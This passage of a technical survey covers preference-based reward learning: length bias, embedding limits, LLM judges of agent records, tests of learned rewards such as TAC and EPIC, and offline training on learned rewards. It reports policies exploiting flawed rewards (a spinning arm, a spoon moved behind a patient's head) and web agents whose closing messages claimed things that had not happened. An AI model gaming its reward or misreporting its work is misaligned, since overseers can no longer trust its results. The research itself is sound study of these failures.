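Length bias is the tendency of a reward model to score longer responses higher regardless of their quality. Adding tokens to a response can raise the sum of its token scores while lowering their average. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens that score 0.03 each, and a second version adds another 100 tokens with lower but still positive scores. The second version has a higher total score and a lower average score.

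| Response | Tokens | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 100 | 3.0 | 0.030 |
| With filler, 0.005 per token | 200 | 3.5 | 0.0175 |
| With a useful caveat, 0.02 per token | 200 | 5.0 | 0.025 |
| With a mistake, −0.01 per token | 200 | 2.0 | 0.010 |

A summed score rises with any addition that scores above zero, including filler, while an averaged score falls with any addition that scores below the current average, even a useful caveat.

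A summed score can also exaggerate a mild preference for length. If people choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time when it has 100 extra tokens, the model can fit this by adding 0.004 to every token's score, giving the longer response an advantage of 0.4. With 1,000 extra tokens, the advantage grows to 4 and the predicted preference to 98%. This is the same per-step constant that affects comparisons between clips of unequal length, and it cancels when token scores are averaged instead of summed.

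Direct preference optimization, one of the methods that "offline RLHF" covers in language-model work, uses a summed score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, write it as

r = λ · sum over tokens of log( π(token) / π_ref(token) )

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the original model and λ is a constant. Each probability depends on the prompt and the preceding text.

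Last-token scoring can still produce length bias, even though it does not sum over tokens. The hidden vector can carry information about the response's length, and if people tended to prefer longer responses, the linear layer can learn to reward length.

### Preferences that an embedding can and cannot explain

Dong and colleagues ask how well any reward can fit the labels once the encoding is fixed. Several annotators see a prompt x and compare two responses, y and y′. Each annotator has a personal utility for every response and follows the Bradley-Terry model. The pooled probability p is the average of the annotators' probabilities of preferring y to y′. The reward has the form g(φ(x, y)), where the embedding φ turns the prompt and response into d numbers and g can be any function, so two responses with the same embedding must get the same reward.

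The reference point is a predictor that knows p for every pair. The excess loss of a reward over this predictor splits exactly into two parts:

excess = E[ KL(p ‖ p̃) ] + E[ KL(p̃ ‖ P_r) ]

KL measures how far the second probability is from the first and is zero when they agree. P_r is the Bradley-Terry prediction under the reward, and p̃ is the average of p over all pairs of responses that the embedding cannot distinguish from (y, y′). The first term, the embedding loss, comes from distinctions that the embedding erases. The second term, the agreement cost, is the misfit between the reward and the preferences that the embedding can still represent.

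A single reward can fail to match the combined preferences of a group even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose three equal-sized groups of annotators rank three responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two thirds of annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, and no reward can score A above B, B above C and C above A. The best-fitting reward gives all three responses the same score.

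The table compares an embedding that distinguishes all three responses with one that merges A and C. For each embedding, it shows the excess loss of the best reward when both responses in a pair are drawn independently at random from the three.

| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C merged | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| All three distinct | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

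The finer embedding removes the first loss, and an equal agreement cost takes its place.

The main theorem gives a lower bound:

excess ≥ 2 · E[(p − p̃)²] + (ℓ² / 2) · C

C is the probability that three random responses form a cycle in which every preference has a probability of at least ½ + δ, with less weight on cycles that contain a very one-sided pair. ℓ is the log-odds of ½ + δ. If each larger embedding keeps every distinction that the smaller one makes, adding entries cannot increase the first term. For the second term, Dong and colleagues prove that a lower bound on C rises, although C itself may not. The bound is also loose, since with δ = 0.1 it is positive only if the typical gap between p and p̃ is below about 3 percentage points.

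Dong and colleagues conclude that the largest embedding can be worse than a medium-sized one, but the theorem does not establish this for ordinary training. A larger embedding still allows every reward that was available before, because g can ignore the new entries, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. They avoid this objection only by assuming that the reward never implies a more extreme preference probability for a pair than p̃ does. This assumption, which they call mild, forces rewards to be exactly equal wherever annotators are evenly split, and the best-fitting reward often violates it.

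In the paper's experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot answers, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions increased. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. This pattern is impossible when the embeddings are nested and the rewards are fully fitted, so incomplete fitting may be the cause where it appears. With a limited number of labels, overfitting would be another reason to prefer a small embedding, but the theorem does not cover sample size.

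Better features cannot remove disagreement between people. If several officials label the epidemic runs and the loss stops falling as features are added, the features may be complete and the officials may want different things. Fitting a separate reward to each official's labels would help to distinguish disagreement from missing features.

The analysis also covers summed token scores. If the embeddings identify every prefix of a response, prefix differences can turn any score of the whole response into a sum over tokens, so the sum imposes no extra limit. (The bound for this case has 8 in place of the 2 above, but the proof supports only 2.)

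### What a judge receives from an agent's record

Software agents are language models that operate a phone, a browser or a code repository. Their records contain screenshots, page text, actions and written reasoning, and can be too long for a model to process in full. Most studies that vary the encoding use a judge, a language model prompted to decide whether the agent completed its task. These judges do not learn from comparisons, so the results show which information a model can use, but not how many labels it needs.

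Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) made the best-controlled comparison in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. They collected 931 records of phone agents, had people mark each as a success or a failure, and varied the screenshots while keeping the judge's instructions fixed. The table shows accuracy for two judge models.

| Screenshots | Resolution of each | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
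|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Full | 87.1% | 83.8% |
| 16 | 1/4 | 91.2% | 86.5% |
| 48 | 1/16 | 90.6% | 85.6% |
| 192 | 1/64 | 86.6% | 82.3% |

The four settings use roughly the same amount of image data, though 16 images at a quarter of full resolution equal four full images, while each of the other rows equals three. Wang and colleagues conclude that fewer, sharper screenshots work better than many blurred ones. However, only 12 of the 931 records have more than 48 screenshots. For the rest, the last two rows contain the same images, so the drop between them comes almost entirely from blurring.

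GPT-5-mini reached 89.6% accuracy with eight evenly spaced screenshots at the normal resolution, compared with 90.8% with 48. Choosing the eight around informative actions, such as text entry, gave 89.3%. Adding the agent's reasoning to three screenshots raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8% but did not improve Qwen's.

A judge from an earlier benchmark, A3, received only the final screen and its text. It was 4 to 14 points less accurate than the judge with 48 screenshots, depending on the model, although its instructions also differed. With GPT-5-mini, it recognised 62% of the successful records, compared with 95% for the judge with 48 screenshots. A final screenshot is a much poorer summary than the hidden vector at a last token, because it shows only the last screen. If the agent changes a setting and then returns to the home screen, the screenshot doesn't show the change.

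A judge given the whole record may not use all of it. Wang and colleagues examined 48 records that at least four of five existing judges got wrong with GPT-5-mini. They attribute the error in 12 of these records to overreliance on the final screen. Only two of the five judges were limited to the last screenshot, so at least two judges with access to earlier steps also got each of the 12 wrong.

### Page text, screenshots and summaries

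*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares judges with expert labels on 1,302 web-agent records. The judge receives the agent's actions and reasoning, with the final page given as text, as a screenshot, in both forms or not at all. It answers several questions, including whether the agent succeeded and whether it got stuck repeating actions. The table gives GPT-4o mini's F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of cases it finds.

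| Final page | Success | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Text and screenshot | 70.6 | 28.4 |
| Text only | 71.7 | 58.3 |
| Screenshot only | 70.8 | 30.8 |
| Neither | 66.7 | 67.3 |

The final page helped the judge recognise success, but its form made little difference. The judge detected repetition best without the page. The actions already show whether the agent repeated itself, and the extra input apparently interfered with the judgement. The same record may therefore need different encodings for different questions.

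In this study, one judge received a language model's summaries of what changed from page to page, while another received the actions, the reasoning and the text of the final page. Both judges used Llama 3.3. Experts agreed with 52.5% of the successes that the first judge reported and 67.7% of those that the second reported. The judges also had different instructions and different ways of turning an answer into a verdict, so the summaries may not account for the whole gap.

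Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, select screenshots instead of summarising them. Their method first lists the task's requirements. A model then describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. The judge receives these requirements, the actions and the screenshots rated above a threshold. The table shows how often three judges agreed with people. It gives an average over the five agents that all three judges assessed, and a separate figure for OpenAI's Operator, whose records often exceed 100 screenshots.

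| Screenshots | GPT-4o, average | o4-mini, average | GPT-4o, Operator | o4-mini, Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final one | 78.4% | 79.5% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| All | 73.9% | 78.7% | 76.7% | 78.3% |
| Selected | 82.9% | 85.7% | 81.8% | 83.7% |

Selection did best in every column. The ranking of the other two depends on the agent, since the final screenshot loses more when the record is long. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the screenshots, because the judge with all of them also received the agent's closing message but not the actions. That message sometimes claimed things that had not happened, and Xue and colleagues consider those false claims a main reason for this judge's low agreement.

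### Records of coding agents

Researchers often train a model to assess a coding agent's record. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) gives the model the full record and trains it to output YES if the agent solved the problem and NO otherwise. The score is P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)), so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give 0.75. In a standard transformer, the log-odds of this score are a linear function of the last hidden vector, so the method is a form of last-token scoring trained on successes and failures instead of comparisons.

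*R2E-Gym* (2025) trains a similar model on the problem, the full record and the final patch, which is the agent's change to the code. The model takes at most 32,000 tokens of input, so longer records have to be shortened.

R4P, the model in *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025), judges an agent's patch without a record of the steps that led to it. On patches from the agent DeepSWE, it performed about as well as a model trained on that agent's records. Other models that read full records did well on one agent but worse on DeepSWE, whose records differed from their training data, while R4P's performance remained consistent. Agents vary in the style of their steps but produce patches in much the same form. R4P also reasons at length before it answers and can compare several patches at once, so leaving out the record may not be what made it robust.

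## Testing a learned reward before using it

The easiest test of a learned reward is to hold out some labelled pairs of trajectories and count how often the model scores the preferred one higher. This requires neither a simulator nor the true reward, but a policy trained on a model that passes can still be useless. Later tests involve editing the trajectories, comparing whole rankings, comparing rewards transition by transition and, finally, training a policy.

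### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Labels contain noise, so even the true reward would not agree with all of them. If the returns in every pair differ by 2, the Bradley-Terry model implies that the true reward agrees with 88% of labels. Two people who label such pairs independently agree on 79% of them (0.88² + 0.12²), so a good reward model can agree with the labels more often than two people agree with each other.

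Easy pairs inflate a reward model's accuracy. If half the pairs compare a good trajectory with a disastrous one, a model that ranks those correctly and guesses on the rest will still be about 75% accurate. Accuracy on pairs whose trajectories are similar in quality is more informative.

Holding out whole trajectories prevents the model from recognising individual runs, but the test runs still come from the same pool and contain the same accidental correlations. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, designed grid tasks to study this problem. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. In recordings where the agent walks to the goal and stops, the water becomes calm at the goal. A reward for calm water can rank those recordings correctly, including held-out ones, but an agent can earn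 it by standing still anywhere.

In these tasks, performance depended mainly on how many of the five training runs learned the wrong goal. In a task with lava to avoid, standard preference learning averaged a return of 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues' method, which builds a complete ranking of the recordings, averaged 17.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0. One successful training run is therefore weak evidence. Training several reward models from different starting weights requires no extra labels and can show whether they learn different goals.

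Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors are harmless and some even help when a policy-gradient algorithm, the usual choice for language models, trains on the reward. In their simplest case, the logit of an answer (the number that sets its probability) grows at the rate

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

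Suppose the average reward is 0.2. If a mediocre answer has probability 0.3 and reward 0.5, its probability grows at a rate of 0.09. If the best answer has probability 0.01 and reward 1, its probability grows at a rate of only 0.008. Training can then stall around the mediocre answer. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer below average prevents this stall.

Shang and colleagues developed versions of accuracy that account for the harm of each error. These were usually better than plain accuracy at predicting a language model's performance after training, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicts how well a reward model picks the best of several responses. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the policy and the reward model came from the same family of models.

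### High accuracy and failed policies

The most thorough study of this gap is *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, by Tien, He and colleagues (2022). Causal confusion means that a model relies on something that accompanies good behaviour in the data but does not make it good. The researchers trained reward networks that score each step, using 52,326 comparisons labelled by a true reward, and tested them on pairs from 60 new trajectories. They used three tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to move its tip to a target, and in the other two, a robot arm has to feed a patient or scratch an itch.

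| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In Reacher, the true reward does not use 8 of the 13 inputs: the sines and cosines of the joint angles, the target's coordinates and the joints' angular velocities. High velocity was slightly correlated with high reward in the data, so the network gave velocity a small positive weight. The trained arm then spun so fast that this small weight produced a large return under the learned reward. Performance improved almost linearly as Tien and colleagues removed these distractor inputs.

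Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, where the misleading input was relevant to the task. The network received the signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions, and nearly all recordings approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward movement in that direction without limit, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Supplying the absolute distance would remove this ambiguity, as the absolute change of stage did for the summed epidemic features.

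The Itch Scratching task shows that an encoding can contain all the necessary information and still be hard to learn from. A scratch counts only if the contact point is far enough from the previous one and the force stays below a limit. The inputs were sufficient to determine whether a scratch counted, but the network didn't learn to do this, even when it was made larger and trained on more data. Adding one input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred drastically improved the policy.

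Leaving out a relevant input can be worse. In a separate Feeding comparison, policies succeeded in 97% of attempts when the reward model could observe the food and in 4% when it could not. A policy trained on the true reward reached 99% without observing the food, so a reward model may need inputs that the policy does not.

Higher validation accuracy didn't reliably lead to a better policy. With noisy labels, reward models that reached 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models that were trained on less data and reached 98.5%.

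All these policies trained in a simulator, where they could move far from the recorded behaviour. Offline training keeps a policy closer to that behaviour, so an arm that spins faster than in any recording is less likely. But if the learned reward ranks the worse of two recorded behaviours higher, offline training does not correct the error.

### Checks on the encoding

The following checks need a trained model and the stored trajectories, and only the last one needs new labels.

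| Check | Expected result | Fault if the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the steps, keeping each transition whole | Summed and per-step scores stay the same | A discount or step-dependent scaling lets order affect the score |
| Cut a trajectory in two and add the scores | For per-step scoring, the sum equals the score of the whole | The model is not additive and cannot score single steps |
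| Extend a trajectory with padding | The score stays the same | Padded steps receive a score of their own |
| Swap in another value of a feature that should not matter | The ranking stays the same | The model uses the feature as a shortcut |
| Change the units of an input and refit | The ranking stays the same | Normalisation is missing or inconsistent |
| Compare trajectories with equal totals | People have no consistent preference | The summed encoding discards something people care about |

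Shuffling may change the scores of a concatenated or recurrent model even if order is irrelevant, because the model never trained on shuffled runs. The change in its accuracy is a better guide. If shuffling leaves the accuracy unchanged, the model ignores order, which is a fault if the labellers care about order.

The cutting check tests whether a trajectory ranker could serve as a reward. The doctor's insulin score fails because two doses of 6 score −2 together but 0 each on their own. A linear model with a constant b in its last layer also fails, but by exactly b for every trajectory, because cutting a trajectory counts b twice. Dropping b before scoring single steps fixes this; otherwise b would be added to every step's reward. For a concatenated network, the check has to include the padding.

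Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) ran the swap check in a simulator in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. A robot has to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in the training data. With ordinary Bradley-Terry training, accuracy was 98.0% on new pairs with the same colours and 54.0% after the colours were swapped. With camera images as input, it fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model trained on images systematically preferred the red cube.

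Hwang and colleagues' own method, ReCouPLe, also trains on a stated reason for each preference, such as "the cube is larger". It splits each trajectory's learned vector into a part along the reason's text embedding and a remainder, and trains the first part to explain the label. On two tasks with opposite colours, its better version reached 82.0% on the swapped picking task, compared with 60.0% for training on both tasks without reasons. Policies they trained offline on these rewards followed the same pattern, so causal confusion can affect a policy even without exploration.

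A fixed pool of trajectories doesn't allow the same run to be recorded again with different colours, but a tester can copy a feature's values from another trajectory and check whether the score changes. This works for features that vary independently of the rest, such as the identity of the hospital. Copying glucose readings without the matching insulin doses would create an impossible record, and a change in its score would prove little. For language models, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) names response length and style as features that should not affect the reward.

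The units check converts glucose from mg/dL to mmol/L, which divides every reading by about 18. If the pipeline scales each feature by its range, the network receives the same inputs and, with the same starting weights, should learn the same ranking. Without scaling, the network receives 7.8 instead of 140, and if the ranking changes, the choice of units was affecting the result.

Exactly equal totals are rare in a pool, so the last check has to use pairs whose totals nearly match. Two people label each pair independently, with the two trajectories in random order. If nothing beyond the totals matters to them, they should agree about half the time. Agreement on 30 of 40 pairs would happen by chance only about once in 900 tests, so it would be strong evidence of a missing feature. Testing per-step scoring requires different pairs, in which both trajectories contain the same transitions in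 a different order.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

TAC measures how well a reward's ranking of trajectories matches a person's. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define it as

TAC = (P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X) · (P + Q + Y) )

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person.

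Their example has four driving outcomes. A safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The fourth is a gamble with a 90% chance of the safe drive and a 10% chance of the crash, so its expected return is 9 − 5 = 4. The reward ranks the gamble above staying parked, but a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of outcomes, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If the reward tied the disputed pair instead, TAC would be 5/√(6 × 5), or about 0.91.

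Without ties, TAC is twice the accuracy minus 1, so five correct pairs out of six give an accuracy of 83% and a TAC of 0.67. Whether TAC is useful as a further test therefore depends on which trajectories it ranks. Muslimani and colleagues recommend trajectories that show clearly different behaviours, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their small grid task, TAC on 12 well-chosen trajectories correlated highly with TAC on 1,200.

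A user study also tested whether TAC helps people choose a reward. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions for an agent that needs food and water. They picked the one that trained the better policy 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, 93% when they also saw TAC, and 95% when they saw both TAC and a plot of the rankings. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so the study does not show how well TAC works with a person's inconsistent judgements.

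In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used human labels for a harder task. Eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Policies trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the practitioners had received TAC scores, compared with 20% when they had not.

The same study trains reward models on a smooth version of TAC, which replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with

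loss = 1 − average of y · tanh(α · (R(A) − R(B)))

where y is 1 if the person prefers A and −1 if the person prefers B, and α sets the steepness. When the model is confidently wrong by a margin of 3, the slope of this loss is about 0.01 with α = 1, compared with 0.95 for the usual loss. Mislabelled pairs therefore have much less influence. In a racing simulator, the new loss led to faster laps than the usual one, at 271 seconds against 278. A model trained this way needs a TAC test on trajectories it has not seen, because training has already raised its TAC on the rest.

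TAC needs only a ranking of trajectories, so it can evaluate a model that ranks them without assigning rewards to single steps, such as the summed network of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. The doctor's insulin score would reach a TAC of 1 on complete treatments, even though it fails the cutting check. Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves TAC unchanged when the trajectories have equal length.

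Another weakness of TAC is that it weights every pair equally. Suppose a reward ranks 500 trajectories correctly except that it puts the worst one first. Only 499 of the 124,750 pairs are in the wrong order, so TAC is still 0.992, but a policy trained to maximise this reward might reproduce the worst behaviour in the set. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard it as an advantage that TAC uses all trajectories and not only the highest-ranked ones. That is reasonable for measuring general agreement with a true reward, but policy training depends most on the top of the ranking.

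Their 500 test trajectories came from saved policies that had trained on the true reward, so training had not pushed them to exploit errors in the learned one, as it had with the spinning Reacher arm. A simple additional test on a fixed pool is to sort it by learned return and have people watch the top ten runs. They should also watch the clips with the highest learned reward, since an otherwise ordinary run may contain a short exploit.

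### Distances between reward functions

Two rewards can differ at every transition and still favour the same policies. Potential-based shaping, for example, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. Over an infinite trajectory, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(start), which is the same for every trajectory from that start. Shaping therefore doesn't change TAC when the trajectories are infinite and share a start. On clips of L steps, the sum also includes γ^L Φ(end), which can change the ranking.

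*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, a distance between rewards that ignores shaping, scale and added constants. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

S, A and S′ are random states and actions drawn independently, with S and S′ from the same distribution. Shaping cancels in this expression. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a set of transitions and converts it to the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 when the rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are opposite.

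Unlike TAC, EPIC compares rewards for single transitions, so it cannot evaluate a model that ranks trajectories. It also needs a reference reward, which the owner of an archive usually doesn't have. EPIC can still measure the difference between two learned rewards, such as those from two training runs, but both may share the same error.

In the original experiments, the distance to the true reward predicted the returns of policies trained on the learned reward, even in new environments. But Tien and colleagues found that this distance can depend on which transitions are used to compute it. The table gives distances to the true reward on the data used for reward learning and on the behaviour of the trained policies.

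| Reward model | Reward-learning data | Policies' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Labels without noise | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The larger network and the one with noisy labels appear better than their counterparts on the reward-learning data, but both are worse on the policies' behaviour, where the larger network's reward is uncorrelated with the true one. Someone who had only the pool to compare the models on would have picked the wrong one in both cases.

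EPIC's random states and actions can also produce transitions that never occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC then evaluates a learned reward outside its training data, where its values are unreliable. The paper proposes a distance that uses a model of the environment to stay close to realistic transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses data that cover few of the possible transitions, as a small pool does. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC is sound, meaning that a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

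### Training a policy as a test

Training a policy on the learned reward takes more resources than any other test, but it is the only one that searches for behaviour that exploits the reward. A bad result can come from either the reward or the training algorithm. To tell which, Tien and colleagues use the learned reward to score both the new policy and one trained on the true reward. In Reacher, the learned reward gave 45.0 to the spinning arm and 3.4 to the arm that reached its target, so the problem was the reward. In HalfCheetah with the largest dataset, it gave 191 to the new policy and 816 to the one trained on the true reward. The learned reward ranked these two policies correctly, so the problem was that the training algorithm had failed to find the better behaviour.

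Good performance by a policy trained on the learned reward is also ambiguous unless policies trained on zero or constant rewards do clearly worse. If the policy's behavior exposes a fault in the reward, new labels may not fix it. Tien and colleagues repeatedly added comparisons that included trajectories from the latest policy, then continued training both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model still had very low test error, but the policy still performed poorly.

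## Training a policy on the learned reward without new data

A reward model can score every transition in the pool, including those in trajectories that nobody compared. Offline reinforcement learning then trains a policy on these rewards. The difficulty is that people judged whole trajectories or clips, while the algorithm uses each step's reward separately.

### Labelling the transitions

How much work the labelling takes depends on the encoding.

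| Model | Reward to store for a step | What the policy must also receive |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step scoring | The network's output | Nothing |
| Linear score of summed features | Weights times the step's features | Nothing |
| Nonlinear score of summed features | Change in score as the running totals grow | The running totals |
| Linear score of concatenated steps | That step's own weights times its features | The step number |
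| Nonlinear score of concatenated steps | Change in score as the step replaces padding | Possibly the whole history |
| Recurrent network | Output at the step | The hidden state |

The additions in the last column make recordings harder to combine. Suppose ten epidemic runs reach almost the same state at step 40. If the state includes running totals, the runs are in ten different states because their histories differ. The algorithm then has fewer recordings for estimating the value of each state. Adding totals for all 312 variables also doubles the policy's input to 624 numbers.

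### Ranked trajectories and offline training

Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *TROFI*, take the direct route. They rank some of the trajectories in a pool, train a T-REX reward on clips from them, and label every state in the pool with it. They then train a policy π with TD3+BC, an offline algorithm that maximises

E[ λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² ], with λ = 2.5 / average |Q|

Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward after action a in state s. The squared term keeps the policy's action close to the recorded one. λ is inversely proportional to the average size of Q, so multiplying all rewards by ten does not change the balance between the two terms.

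Adding a constant to every reward does change the balance. Suppose the average Q is 10 and some action is worth 1 more than the recorded one. λ is then 0.25, so choosing that action adds 0.25 to the first term. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no runs that end early, adding 1 to every reward raises every Q by 100. λ falls to 0.023, so the same action adds only 0.023, an eleventh as much. The constant therefore affects how closely the policy imitates the data, but comparisons between equally long clips cannot determine it.

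The next table averages the scores that Sestini and colleagues report for twelve D4RL datasets of the Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d robots.

| Training signal | Average score |
|---|---|
| True reward | 82.7 |
| TROFI, best share of ranked trajectories for each dataset | 84.8 |
| TROFI, all trajectories ranked | 80.0 |
| TROFI, 50% ranked | 82.3 |
| TROFI, 10% ranked | 80.9 |
| TROFI, 5% ranked | 80.3 |
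| Imitation only | 48.6 |
| Constant reward | 36.4 |
| Random reward | 25.0 |

The paper's main results use the second row, which makes TROFI look better than the true reward. But Sestini and colleagues chose the share of ranked trajectories separately for each dataset in preliminary runs. Someone without a true reward could not choose the share that way, and with any fixed share TROFI scores slightly below the true reward. The more useful finding is that the score drops little when few trajectories are ranked. For Hopper, 5% of the pool is about ten trajectories.

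TROFI's rankings came from true returns, so they contained no human error. A separate offline study by Tu and colleagues lists an average of 51.9 for TD3+BC with rewards learned from crowd workers' comparisons. On the same nine datasets, TROFI with 50% of trajectories ranked averages 74.6. Noisy labels may explain part of this gap, but the two implementations also differ.

Sestini and colleagues also tested TROFI in a 3D city game, where it scored 34.5, compared with 34.4 for training on the true reward. They conclude that rankings can replace a carefully engineered reward. However, training with a constant reward scored 33.1 and imitation scored 33.8, so policies trained on this pool do almost as well without an informative reward.

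### Why a learned reward can beat the true one

On some datasets, TROFI did better than training on the true reward, and Sestini and colleagues examined the value function, Q, to find out why. They measured how well Q correlates with the discounted rewards that follow in the data, using the same reward that had labelled the pool. They also took states from expert recordings and counted how often Q rated the expert's action above a random one. Each cell gives the result for TROFI, then for the true reward.

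| Dataset | Score | Correlation | Expert action rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-medium | 55.1 / 48.2 | 0.56 / 0.14 | 18% / 9% |
| Hopper-medium | 80.3 / 59.3 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 26% / 10% |
| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | 45.3 / 44.2 | 0.59 / 0.74 | 14% / 12% |
| Walker2d-medium | 76.8 / 83.8 | 0.45 / 0.53 | 0% / 10% |

The proposed explanation is that some rewards are easier for a value function to learn. In three of the four rows, the reward with the higher correlation also led to the higher score. Rescaling the true HalfCheetah reward to resemble the learned one improved the policy. If the rescaling also shifted the reward, the improvement could also be due to a changed balance between reward and imitation.

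The last column is more worrying than the paper suggests. The value functions rate random actions above the expert's well over half the time, which is much worse than ordering the actions at random. The imitation term is probably what stops the policy from choosing such actions. Neither measure tests whether the reward matches anyone's preferences, because the correlation compares Q only with the reward it was trained on.

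### How errors join into a bad path

Imitation and pessimism discourage actions that are missing from the pool, but they give little protection against a wrong reward on a recorded action. For example, trajectories A and B start in the same state and cross halfway, where a policy can continue along either one. The table gives the reward for each half of each trajectory.

| Path | True rewards | True return | Learned rewards | Learned return |
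|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 + 4 | 4 | 3 + 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 + 1 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 3 |
| Start of A, end of B | 0 + 1 | 1 | 3 + 2 | 5 |
| Start of B, end of A | 2 + 4 | 6 | 1 + 1 | 2 |

The failure develops in four steps:

1. The labels describe only A and B as wholes. The learned reward gives both exactly the right return, so it fits every comparison between them as well as the true reward does.
2. The split between the halves is wrong. The learned reward overestimates the start of A by 3 and the end of B by 1.
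3. The training algorithm looks for the highest total and finds 5, by joining the two overestimated halves.
4. The policy follows this path and earns 1, less than either recording.

Joining pieces of different trajectories is normally the main advantage of offline reinforcement learning over imitation. With the true reward, the same algorithm would have found the path worth 6.

A person who compared the two first halves directly would prefer B's, which would expose the error. Shorter clips therefore help locate reward within a trajectory, although each shows less of what follows. Adding running totals to the state can also protect against the error, because A and B are no longer in the same state at the crossing if their totals differ.

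### Relying on the returns of recorded trajectories

*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes this failure with a similar example and proposes DTR, a method that limits joining. DTR builds on the Decision Transformer, a network that predicts the next action from recent states and actions and the return still to come. During training, this is the return the recording went on to achieve. When acting, the network instead receives a high target return and reproduces behaviour that led to such returns.

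In the example, a target of 4 matches trajectory A. Subtracting the learned reward of 3 for the first half leaves a target of 1, which again matches A. The network depends mainly on the returns of recorded trajectories, which the labels determine best. The network also fails to find the path worth 6.

DTR therefore adds a Q-function trained on the learned step rewards and minimises

loss = prediction error − λ · Q

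where λ starts at zero and grows steadily. Early in training the policy follows the recordings with high returns, and later it can join pieces near them. When the policy acts, DTR tries five target returns, from half to twice the highest in the pool, and takes the proposed action with the highest Q.

Tu and colleagues also normalise the rewards from each of several reward networks before averaging them, rather than normalising the average. This spreads out the networks' nearly equal rewards while amplifying their errors less.

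The next table gives average scores when crowd workers provide the labels. Locomotion covers nine Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d datasets. Manipulation covers six datasets in which a robot hand uses a pen, a door or a hammer.

| Policy training | Locomotion | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | 73.3 | 38.1 |
| Decision Transformer | 67.5 | 41.3 |
| Transformer with Q-function (QT) | 78.3 | 41.1 |
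| DTR | 82.9 | 49.1 |

Tu and colleagues report that DTR beat an earlier method, which scored 77.4, by 7.1% on locomotion. It beat QT, which they also ran, by 5.8%. DTR scored 79.6 without the growing λ and 80.3 without the new normalisation.

The Decision Transformer joins pieces of trajectories least and did worse on locomotion than implicit Q-learning, so joining seems to help more than it hurts on the locomotion datasets, even with a learned reward. On the two pen datasets, however, the Decision Transformer beat DTR. In the same study, reward models that score each step separately gave more stable results than transformer reward models, which agrees with the later re-run of the Preference Transformer comparison.

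### Weighting steps by similarity to a demonstration

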